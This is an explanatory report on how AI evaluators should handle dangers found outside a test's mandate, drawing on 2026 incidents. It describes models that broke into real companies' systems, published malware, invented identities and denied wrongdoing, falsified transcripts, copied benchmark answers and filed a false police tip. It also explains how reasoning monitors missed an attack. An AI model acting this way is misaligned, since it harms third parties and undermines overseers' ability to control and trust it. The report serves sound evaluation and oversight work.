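# What AI evaluators should do when they find dangers they were not asked to look for

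## Who tests AI models, and what falls outside the test

The developers of large AI models (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) test their models before and after release, and they let some outsiders do the same. An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. The results influence whether the developer releases the model and with what protections.

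Each evaluation has an agreed subject, but a general-purpose model tested on its French also has knowledge of chemistry, law and computer security. Evaluators therefore sometimes find a serious capability, behaviour or fault that nobody engaged them to look for. They have little guidance on who should hear of such an out-of-mandate finding, or how soon. Longpre and Appel wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers lack clarity about what to report, when and to whom. Many report nothing, or tell one developer but not the other firms that the flaw affects.

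### What evaluators do

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes evaluators mainly by whether they work before or after a model's release. Pre-deployment evaluators usually work on a checkpoint, a saved state of a model still in development, and look for dangerous capabilities and safety gaps before users encounter them. Post-deployment evaluators monitor a model already in use for new risks and check that its safeguards still work.

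Evaluators run several kinds of tests. In a capability assessment, they try to find out whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks. In a propensity assessment, they examine whether the model is inclined to deceive, flatter or sabotage. Safeguard testing means deliberately attacking the model's protections. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

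*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes testing in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something concerning or surprising, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work. For significant jumps in capability, they bring in experts to probe the model by hand, which can take several more weeks. The institute called this its ideal, but there is often too little time for it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If automated tests turn up a surprise in a test that short, there is no time for the later tiers.

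### The kinds of evaluator

Longpre and Appel, writing for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, grade evaluations by their independence from the developer. First-party evaluations are done by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluations by contracted researchers, and third-party evaluations by people with no contract with the developer, though there are grey areas all along the scale. The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, applies the term to outside assessors whom a developer engages. This looser usage obscures the fact that contracted evaluators have usually signed a confidentiality agreement and independent researchers usually have not, which matters a good deal when they find something outside their mandate.

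The developer's own staff know the system best and have the deepest access to it, but they work for a company that has a launch date to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest that includes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

Contracted evaluators are a small group, and most specialise. METR measures, among other things, a model's ability to carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals at odds with the developer's. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity and SecureBio on biology. The Forum says developers hire them to confirm the developer's own tests, to try different methods, or to supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Brundage and colleagues found that the contracts are nearly always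 confidential and negotiated case by case, and evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Government institutes are harder to place on the Stanford scale. The best known are UK AISI, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They answer to a government, but their access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements with developers. They also have knowledge of national security threats that other evaluators lack.

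Independent researchers, in universities and elsewhere, mostly test publicly available AI products. This black-box access lets them send questions and study the answers, but they cannot look inside the model or switch off its filters.

In a newer arrangement, outside evaluators work within the company. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that work through many steps with software tools). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more. Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems outside their scope, and employees may tell them about concerns they have not raised with management. If the arrangement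 spreads, out-of-mandate findings will probably become more common.

### The two halves of a mandate

An evaluator's mandate covers what the evaluator is to measure, and also which systems the evaluator and the model under test may touch.

Evaluators have fairly detailed guidance on measurement. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, and to acknowledge what they leave out. The definition also limits what anyone can later claim from the results. UK AISI has gone further and practised a form of preregistration. Before the model arrives, its staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report, including the headline statements they expect to make. This guards well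 against hasty work under deadline, but it leaves a result nobody foresaw without a baseline, a scoring rule or a place in the draft.

The other half is the authorisation boundary, a phrase OpenAI (2026) used in an August post about a UK AISI test of hacking skill. The models had permission to attack a set of simulated networks and retrieve a hidden "flag" from them, but not to interact with outside systems. This boundary was clearer to the staff than to the models. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no rule for the open internet connection the institute had provided so the models could download tools.

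The consequences of going outside a test's scope depend on which half of the scope is exceeded. An evaluator who notices an unexpected skill has so far only read a log, but a test that crosses the authorisation boundary reaches other people's computers.

Evaluators also run many tests with some of the model's safeguards off, which affects what they find and how they should interpret it. When a model refuses a request, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. Charnock and colleagues write that the guardrails on a released model "can obscure true capability ceilings". UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to turn filters on and off. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science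 wants evaluators to record which safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

An evaluator cannot tell from the log alone whether a startling answer is one that no customer could get or one that customers will get once somebody finds a way past the filters.

### Four kinds of out-of-mandate finding

Careful work makes these findings more likely. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, especially where a run failed or looks odd. It advises using automated scanners when there are too many transcripts for people to read.

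In the simplest case, the model may turn out to be good at something outside the field being tested. Evaluators scoring its translation of a technical manual might notice that the output also includes an unrequested method for breaking into the machine the manual describes. Such a capability can be hard for them to judge. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones, but evaluators who find a capability outside their mandate will often specialize in a different field.

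Evaluators may also be surprised by how the model behaves. A model with a programming task may delete the checks that its program fails, or copy from a solution file that someone left in the test environment. The Network lists both, mainly as threats to the accuracy of the score. They are also evidence about the model, since one that cheats on a test may do the same with a customer's work. Deception is another example, though whether it is outside the mandate depends on the evaluator. Apollo Research would often be testing for it, while a team that measures programming skill would not.

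An unsanctioned action is anything a model does beyond the authorisation boundary. OpenAI reported that during one of Irregular's exercises in 2026, a model broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target and a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. In this case, someone outside the test has already suffered an intrusion. The evaluator's own mistake may have helped cause it, in which case an honest report would include that mistake.

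The last kind is a fault in the developer's safeguards or conduct. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, give the example of evaluators who discover that a monitoring system the developer had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity by AI agents. METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but METR was there to look for them. The same discovery would have been outside the mandate of someone engaged to test the model's biology capabilities. The paper's rule of thumb for published reports is that evaluators may omit information clearly outside the scope, provided that this does not obscure material safety concerns. That seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as "material", and the evaluator may not have the expertise to judge that.

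One event can belong to more than one kind. The agents in UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) invented identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project, so they were both deceiving people and acting on real systems. A finding that was outside the mandate can also come within it later. By late September 2026, two months after that incident, UK AISI had published an evaluation that measures how often models attempt unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulation.

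### Who has a stake in hearing of it

The developer can usually do the most about a fault in its model, and has an obvious interest in hearing about it first. It also wants to protect its release date, reputation and trade secrets. Some of its reasons for caution are good. A false alarm just before a launch is expensive, and Hurel and colleagues found that developers worry about evaluators leaking proprietary details or exposing a model to theft. But when a finding goes to the developer, the company that would lose money from a delay also decides whether the finding justifies one.

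Affected third parties are the people and organisations that a danger puts at risk or has already harmed. They want to hear about it at once and in enough detail to protect themselves, though they may have no connection with AI testing. In UK AISI's case they included GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and some of its users. Other developers can also have a stake because, as Longpre and Appel point out, a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. But warning them means telling a company's competitors about a flaw in its system, possibly before it has a fix.

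Governments want early notice of dangers so that they can prepare, and may want it before the public has it. They can also have reasons to withhold findings from the developer, though people usually worry about developers withholding information from governments. In 2024, UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might relate to national security risks.

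Finally, the public has an interest in knowing whether a product is safe before relying on it, and in keeping dangerous details out of circulation. Longpre and Appel propose a coordinating centre that would pass reports to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public only after a delay. None of these parties is neutral, and neither is the evaluator. It may lose access to a developer's next model if it embarrasses the developer, and may lose its credibility if it keeps quiet about a real danger.

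### An invented case

Suppose a small nonprofit is measuring the software skills of an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement with the model's developer. The nonprofit's staff are programmers. They have a version of the model with some safeguards turned off, because the developer wants to know the most it can do.

A week before the release date, one of the nonprofit's evaluators reads the log of a run that ended strangely. The model was asked to write a program for a laboratory, but partway through it produced several pages of what looks like expert help in a field of biology. Nobody at the nonprofit can tell whether the pages are textbook material, plausible-sounding nonsense, or something that would help a person do serious harm.

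The programmers also do not know whether the version that goes on sale will refuse to write such material. The developer's own biologists, or another contractor's, may have examined exactly this ability months ago and judged it acceptable, or the developer may never have looked. The programmers could ask an outside biologist to read the pages, but that would mean showing confidential and possibly dangerous text to one more person, and they are not sure their agreement allows it.

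## What evaluators and developers did in the incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, evaluators and developers had to deal publicly with a series of out-of-mandate findings. Unlike the nonprofit's pages of biology, nearly all of these were unsanctioned actions, and most came from tests of hacking skill with the developer's filters off. But the people involved faced the same questions about when to stop, whom to tell and how soon to publish, and most gave enough dates to show how long each step took.

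### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first case came to light through the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models on hacking tasks in an environment without direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine that was online, and used it to break into Hugging Face. They took answers to the evaluation from the company's database, according to Robinson's (2026) comparison of that summer's incidents for readers in legal technology.

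Hugging Face's security team detected the break-in on its own and began to contain it. The company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. The following week OpenAI acknowledged breaches of several other services. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports this sequence. Hugging Face's staff had trouble analysing the attack because the safety filters on leading AI models blocked their questions about it, and they had to switch to a model they could run themselves. If OpenAI had told them earlier and shared its logs, they might have avoided some of that work.

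OpenAI's staff may have had an earlier chance to notice that something was wrong. The Washington Post, in an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, reported that a group of models in a cybersecurity test that spring did something other than answer the questions, and that staff did not notice for weeks.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The dates below come from the company's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have reached the internet. The reviewers found suspicious transcripts that day, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three models.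 The earliest dated from April.

All three incidents involved test environments that Irregular ran. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. In one incident, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database of customer-facing systems holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

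On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic left out the organisations' names, which spared them embarrassment and possibly further attacks. But it published before the third organisation had heard about its incident, and that organisation could have read the news without recognising itself. The models had obtained credentials in all three incidents, so the third organisation would not have known to change its passwords. Waiting would have had a drawback too, since it would have delayed Anthropic's call for other developers to search their records.

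The July review was incomplete. In August, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation when they found a set that the first search had missed, from tests with internet access. Anthropic had given that search to an AI agent to save time. The missed transcripts included a record of a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

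By the time Anthropic published this on 9 September, it had notified everyone affected and run a second, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

### Irregular's other customers

On 27 July, Anthropic warned Irregular about a test environment that other developers' models had also used. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet too. This was the case in which a real website had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI published an account of it on 4 August, six days after hearing of it. The account said that the affected third parties knew about the incident, but not when they had found out. OpenAI also promised to set up clearer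 processes for notifying people of incidents and escalating them, which suggests that the existing processes were not clear enough.

This was the kind of shared flaw that Longpre and Appel feared would go unreported. The warning got through because the two developers shared a contractor, so Anthropic did not have to contact a competitor directly.

The press first reported Meta's case. Meta then confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The news site The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal systems. When Robinson wrote on 10 August, Meta had not confirmed this or published a full report, so the public did not know when anyone had noticed the incident or told the affected company. Irregular's spokesperson attributed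 the incident to the same environment that Anthropic had described the week before.

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, after all the customers concerned had commented, and explained that it had waited for them to do so. A contractor with several clients has good reason to wait, and Irregular wrote that it had fixed the fault before the first of them published. Before this account appeared, readers could already learn that several announcements had one cause, because the spokesperson had linked Meta's case to Anthropic's and OpenAI had mentioned related incidents at other developers. But Irregular referred only to "a few" customers and did not give a number.

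### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is the clearest example of an evaluator itself finding something outside its mandate. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from.

The evaluation team began reading the model's activity within minutes of the alert. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and declared a security incident. They stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

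They then spent several days reading all 122 runs, partly with automated scanners, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

People outside the institute had also noticed. The maintainer of the open-source project refused the change. While the agent was still running, another GitHub user publicly called the change malware. The agent denied this and used a second false identity to support its denial. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

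UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published the next day. Its announcement says that GitHub heard before publication, but gives no date for telling either GitHub or Anthropic. Anthropic had heard by 4 August. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it said it was doing its own investigation and looked forward to learning more from the institute. GitHub suspended the agent's account, as Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* notes, and helped the institute remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

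The missing dates are when the developer of the model behind most of the actions and the platform where most of the visible damage could have occurred were told. Other evaluators would benefit from knowing whether either heard on the first day or the last.

UK AISI probably needed part of those six days to work out what had happened, because GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Neither developer could have understood this from its own model's log, and only the institute had both logs. But a first warning could have been short, since the institute already knew on the first day that one model had acted against a real project.

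### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Frontier Security, an American testing firm, found a milder problem in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. While the firm was running the model on benchmark software from UK AISI, the model fetched the answers from GitHub instead of solving the tasks. No private systems were involved. The main harm was an inaccurate score, which could have misled anyone who relied on it.

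Frontier published the finding and had to clarify it on 8 August. The test environment did not have open internet access, but the list of sites it permitted for software maintenance included GitHub. Robinson therefore treats the case as a failure of benchmark integrity and network controls, not as an escape. He also points out that Frontier sells model evaluations, and that its chief executive told Bloomberg the model lacked guardrails that would have prevented the behaviour. Both the fault in the test and the model's behaviour were real findings, but the second is better publicity for a company that sells evaluations.

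Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Telling the developer before anyone else is less useful than it would be for a model available only through a company's own service, because the developer cannot fix the copies that other people already have.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

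The police learned of the false tip on Wednesday 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never gone to detectives. Anthropic published its account two days later. The police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the tip.

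Anthropic may not have known about the tip for much of those two months. Fortune gives no date for the discovery, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from poor detection and how much from a decision to wait, though the difference may not have mattered much to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such actions, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged them significantly less severe than the July break-ins. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Its ranking is reasonable if severity means damage to computer systems, but the police were thinking of the victims' families and investigators' time, both of which a spam filter protected. A developer that uses its own ranking to decide how quickly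 to tell people will sometimes be late in telling them about the incidents that matter most to them.

### The intervals compared

The table gives the time between steps in days. Where a source gives only a month, the table gives a range.

| Case | First act to discovery | Discovery to telling the developer | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No date | Developer's own test | Victim detected it independently | 5, from the victim's announcement |
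| Anthropic, first three incidents | About 85 to 115 for the earliest | Developer found them | 3 for two organisations, more than 6 for the third | 6 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | About 180 to 240 | Developer found it | 39 at most | 9 to 39 |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | No date | 2 at most | No date | 8 at most |
| UK AISI | 3 | 6 for OpenAI, 7 at most for Anthropic | 7 at most for GitHub | 7 |
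| False tip in Philadelphia | No date | Developer found it | 81, from the act | 83, from the act |

The count for Irregular's tests of OpenAI models starts on 27 July, when Irregular heard from Anthropic. The Meta and Kimi K3 cases are missing because public accounts of them lack the necessary dates.

In incidents with a known discovery date, publication usually followed within about a week. The much longer delays came before discovery, when a model had already acted on someone else's systems but nobody at the developer or the evaluator knew. Better detection would have shortened the delay for the people affected by months, compared with only days for faster publication.

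### Why it took so long to notice

UK AISI's alarm came from general security monitoring of its network. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation, and has since begun to introduce some. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and might not have searched without OpenAI's announcement.

Tests of hacking skill are particularly hard to monitor because a program that tries to steal passwords, which would cause alarm in an ordinary company, may be doing what the evaluator asked. Irregular found that most existing monitoring tools flag legitimate attacks along with illegitimate ones. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically has two or three days to deliver results from thousands of runs, so its staff cannot read them all closely.

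AI systems can read more, but they have their own blind spots. One caused the gap in Anthropic's July search. Another appeared when Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Evaluators would be wise to check what a model did on the network as well as how it explained itself, since network traffic alerted UK AISI.

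Evaluators also cannot count on the victims to notice. Hugging Face and some GitHub users noticed, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached and the Philadelphia police did not.

### Fast accounts and accurate ones

Anthropic published its first account quickly but later had to withdraw an important part of it. On 30 July, it wrote that the models had generally mistaken the real systems for parts of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

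By the end of August, Anthropic was describing alignment problems alongside the operational failure (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it went further and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Meanwhile, its researchers had run experiments on the transcripts. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but largely carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, which suggests that the original model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever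 way let it continue.

The encouraging example also became less reassuring. When the researchers restarted the research model, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a company's database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company would have wanted to know that immediately, whatever the model had been thinking.

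Anthropic explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. That is true but incomplete. UK AISI also published quickly, a week after its investigation began, but wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic could have left that question open too. On the day of its announcement, The Record pointed out that the company's own researchers had found that reasoning models often hide their true thought processes. The mistaken account was also more favorable to Anthropic, which made the models. To its credit, Anthropic corrected the account itself within six weeks and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

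Later evidence supported UK AISI's caution. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated repeats of the institute's test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

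It is still debatable how much the models are to blame. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets when UK AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters. Irregular thought the incident in its own environment showed nothing particularly notable about any specific model. The test setups clearly contributed. UK AISI had misconfigured some of its tasks, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no solution within the rules.

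In Anthropic's simulation of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models may have behaved differently because they were better at recognising a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Even so, a difference that large suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the setup.

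Axios corrected its story *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models had not "escaped" their test environment. Someone had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. That mistake calls for checking the connections before a test, whereas a model that breaks through a barrier calls for a stronger barrier.

Most of these corrections concerned why something had happened. The dates and the systems involved needed less revision, although Anthropic's July count of incidents was one too low. Affected third parties mostly need to know the dates and systems first, so that they can change passwords, remove malicious code or look for missing data. An evaluator can give them those details within days and say plainly that it does not yet know why the model acted as it did.

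Waiting until everything was certain would also have carried risks. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led to Anthropic's review two days later. As a result of that review, Irregular learned that its environment was faulty, and OpenAI then learned of a second set of incidents. If OpenAI had spent six weeks perfecting its account, Irregular's environment might have stayed connected to the internet for much of that time, with more models attacking whatever they found there. Someone else might have discovered the fault, but nobody had done so since at least January.

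### What so few cases cannot show

These incidents are too few to show how often models take unsanctioned actions, and several are not independent, because cases from more than one developer involved the same Irregular test scenario. In Anthropic's first review, 6 runs out of 141,006 led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. In UK AISI's evaluation, 10 runs out of 122 involved an unsanctioned action, or about 1 in 12. The two figures count different acts by different models in different conditions, and a customer can't infer much about ordinary use from either.

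The intervals are not a reliable guide to normal practice either. Most of the quick announcements came in the two weeks after OpenAI's, when journalists and other developers were paying close attention. A company might take longer when fewer people are watching. Meta's case became public with very few details, and other incidents may have gone unnoticed or been settled privately between a developer and its evaluator.

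Unsanctioned actions are also easier to discover than some other out-of-mandate findings, because they leave traces on other people's computers. The nonprofit's pages of biology would leave no such traces and no victim to notify, and publishing the details could be dangerous. The decisions UK AISI and Anthropic made in July are of little help with a finding like that.

The cases also don't show what happens when a developer wants an evaluator to keep quiet. UK AISI, a government body, published its findings the day after telling OpenAI, and OpenAI thanked it. A small contractor with a confidentiality agreement might have found it harder to publish.

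## Stopping the test and checking whether the finding is real

The nonprofit's programmers have a log they do not understand, and the release is a week away. Before they tell anyone outside, they have to preserve the evidence and decide whether to keep testing.

### When to stop

Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) proposed running a monitor alongside any AI agent that people test on the open internet. The monitor would stop an unsafe test, then rank and log the suspect behaviour for people to examine. In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a similar monitor. The evaluator gives the monitor a description of what the exercise permits. If a run goes beyond that, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

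This rule suits unsanctioned actions, because a longer run may do more harm to someone outside the test. But pages of biology harm nobody while they stay in a log. The programmers can keep measuring software skills, but they should hold back tasks likely to produce more of these pages until they know who may read them.

Evaluators also have to decide how many runs to stop. Anthropic was sensible to halt all its cyber evaluations in July on suspicion alone, since a fault in a shared test environment affects every run in it. If the environment is sound and one run goes wrong, stopping that run may be enough.

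A pause uses up scarce time when an evaluator has less than a week with a model, and people working to a deadline can usually find a reason to carry on, so it is safer to write the stop rule before the test begins. Anthropic's practices also call for limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and advise against telling the model that it has no access. If a model is told it has no access and then finds some, it has not clearly broken a rule, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

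### What to isolate and what to keep

After stopping a run, evaluators should cut the machine off from the network, as UK AISI did in July, and cancel any passwords or access keys the model had, including those for accounts it created. They should copy the machine's memory and disk before shutting it down, because some evidence exists only in memory.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should record, and an evaluator can use the same list to decide what to save. It includes the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, the time and computing budget, and the harness, meaning the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of its work. A change in any of these could make the finding disappear. The evaluator should also keep the full transcript with the model's reasoning, the network logs and a copy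 of the test environment, and ask the developer not to delete the checkpoint.

The transcript alone may not be reliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. Evaluators therefore need at least one set of logs that the model cannot access. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* recommends protecting recording tools as security-critical infrastructure, for much the same reason.

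### Who inside the evaluator may know

Evaluators restrict information even among their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model wrote, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda" even when everyone in the conversation knows its identity.

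These rules prevent leaks, but they could keep a finding from a colleague who would understand it. To avoid this, an evaluator could name someone in advance, outside the test team, who may read any finding and decide who else needs to see it. That person should have a deadline. METR's security systems escalate certain alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours, and a similar limit would stop a worrying log from sitting in one programmer's inbox over a weekend.

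### Repeating the result safely

Some findings come from a faulty test, and reading the log carefully may be enough to show this. OpenAI's playbook lists several faults that can distort a score. The model may have found the answer online or memorised it in training, or the task may have been impossible. If the biology pages were copied from a published article, they show little about the model's own ability, although the article may still be dangerous.

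The evaluator can repeat an unsanctioned action in a simulation of the outside world. When Anthropic tested a deliberately misaligned model on scenarios drawn from the summer's incidents, a second language model made up the response to each command, so no command reached a real system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulator that uses a copy of the original code and a database of earlier responses. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to identify the real record in pairs that each contained one real and one simulated record. It wrongly chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

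Evaluators should be more restrained when checking a dangerous capability, since every successful repeat produces more dangerous text. The programmers could run the original prompt a few more times with the same settings and count how often the model returns to the subject. They should not ask it to expand or correct the pages, or search for a prompt that works better. A run with the normal safeguards on would show whether an ordinary customer could get the same text in the same way, but it would not rule out that a more determined customer could get it.

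Repeating a test only a few times can also make a danger look rarer than it is. In a UK AISI test of hacking skill that OpenAI cites, increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A method that works once in 50 attempts is serious if each attempt costs a few dollars.

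### When to bring in a specialist

If the seriousness of the finding depends on knowledge the programmers lack, they need a specialist as soon as they have ruled out the obvious faults. Until the specialist has assessed the finding, they should record its severity as unknown. They may be tempted to record it as low because none of them can say what is wrong with it.

Evaluators should choose the specialist carefully. OpenAI uses a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, written and reviewed by virologists with doctorates. When SecureBio gave its test to 36 virology experts, they scored 22.1% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. If virologists do that poorly on virology questions, a biologist from another field might not recognise a dangerous answer and could easily be impressed by a wrong one.

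The developer may already work with people who can judge this kind of material. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with the biology filters off, so at least one outside group had both the expertise and OpenAI's permission to see it. An evaluator in the nonprofit's position could ask its developer for a contact like that without describing the pages in detail. If it has to find its own specialist, it should show them only the passages needed for a judgement.

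### Grading the finding

Checking a finding can take days, and some dangers are too urgent for that. The evaluator needs to roughly grade the danger early on to decide whether a warning can wait until the check is finished.

OpenAI grades the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had seen behaviour at this level only in artificial tests of its monitor. The company has separate thresholds for capabilities. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering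 without human help.

These scales measure severity but not how soon harm could follow or whether anyone could undo it. The table adds both, along with likelihood.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Minor, such as an overstated result | Behaviour at OpenAI's level 3 | Behaviour at level 4, or a capability at High or above |
| Likelihood | Seen once, not yet repeated | Repeated, but only at high cost or with safeguards off | Cheap to repeat, or seen in ordinary use |
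| Imminence | No release planned | Release within weeks | Model already in use, or harm under way |
| Reversibility | Developer can undo the harm | Developer can undo part of it | Nobody can undo it, for instance because people have downloaded the model |

A reasonable rule is to give notice before checking is complete if harm of severity 2 or above is already under way, or if severity could be 3 and either imminence or reversibility is graded at least 2. The rule does not include likelihood because further checking will change that grade the most.

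The evaluator should tell the developer about the biology pages now, because their severity might be 3 and the release is a week away. If the finding is that a model exaggerates its results in a programming test, the evaluator can finish checking before reporting it.

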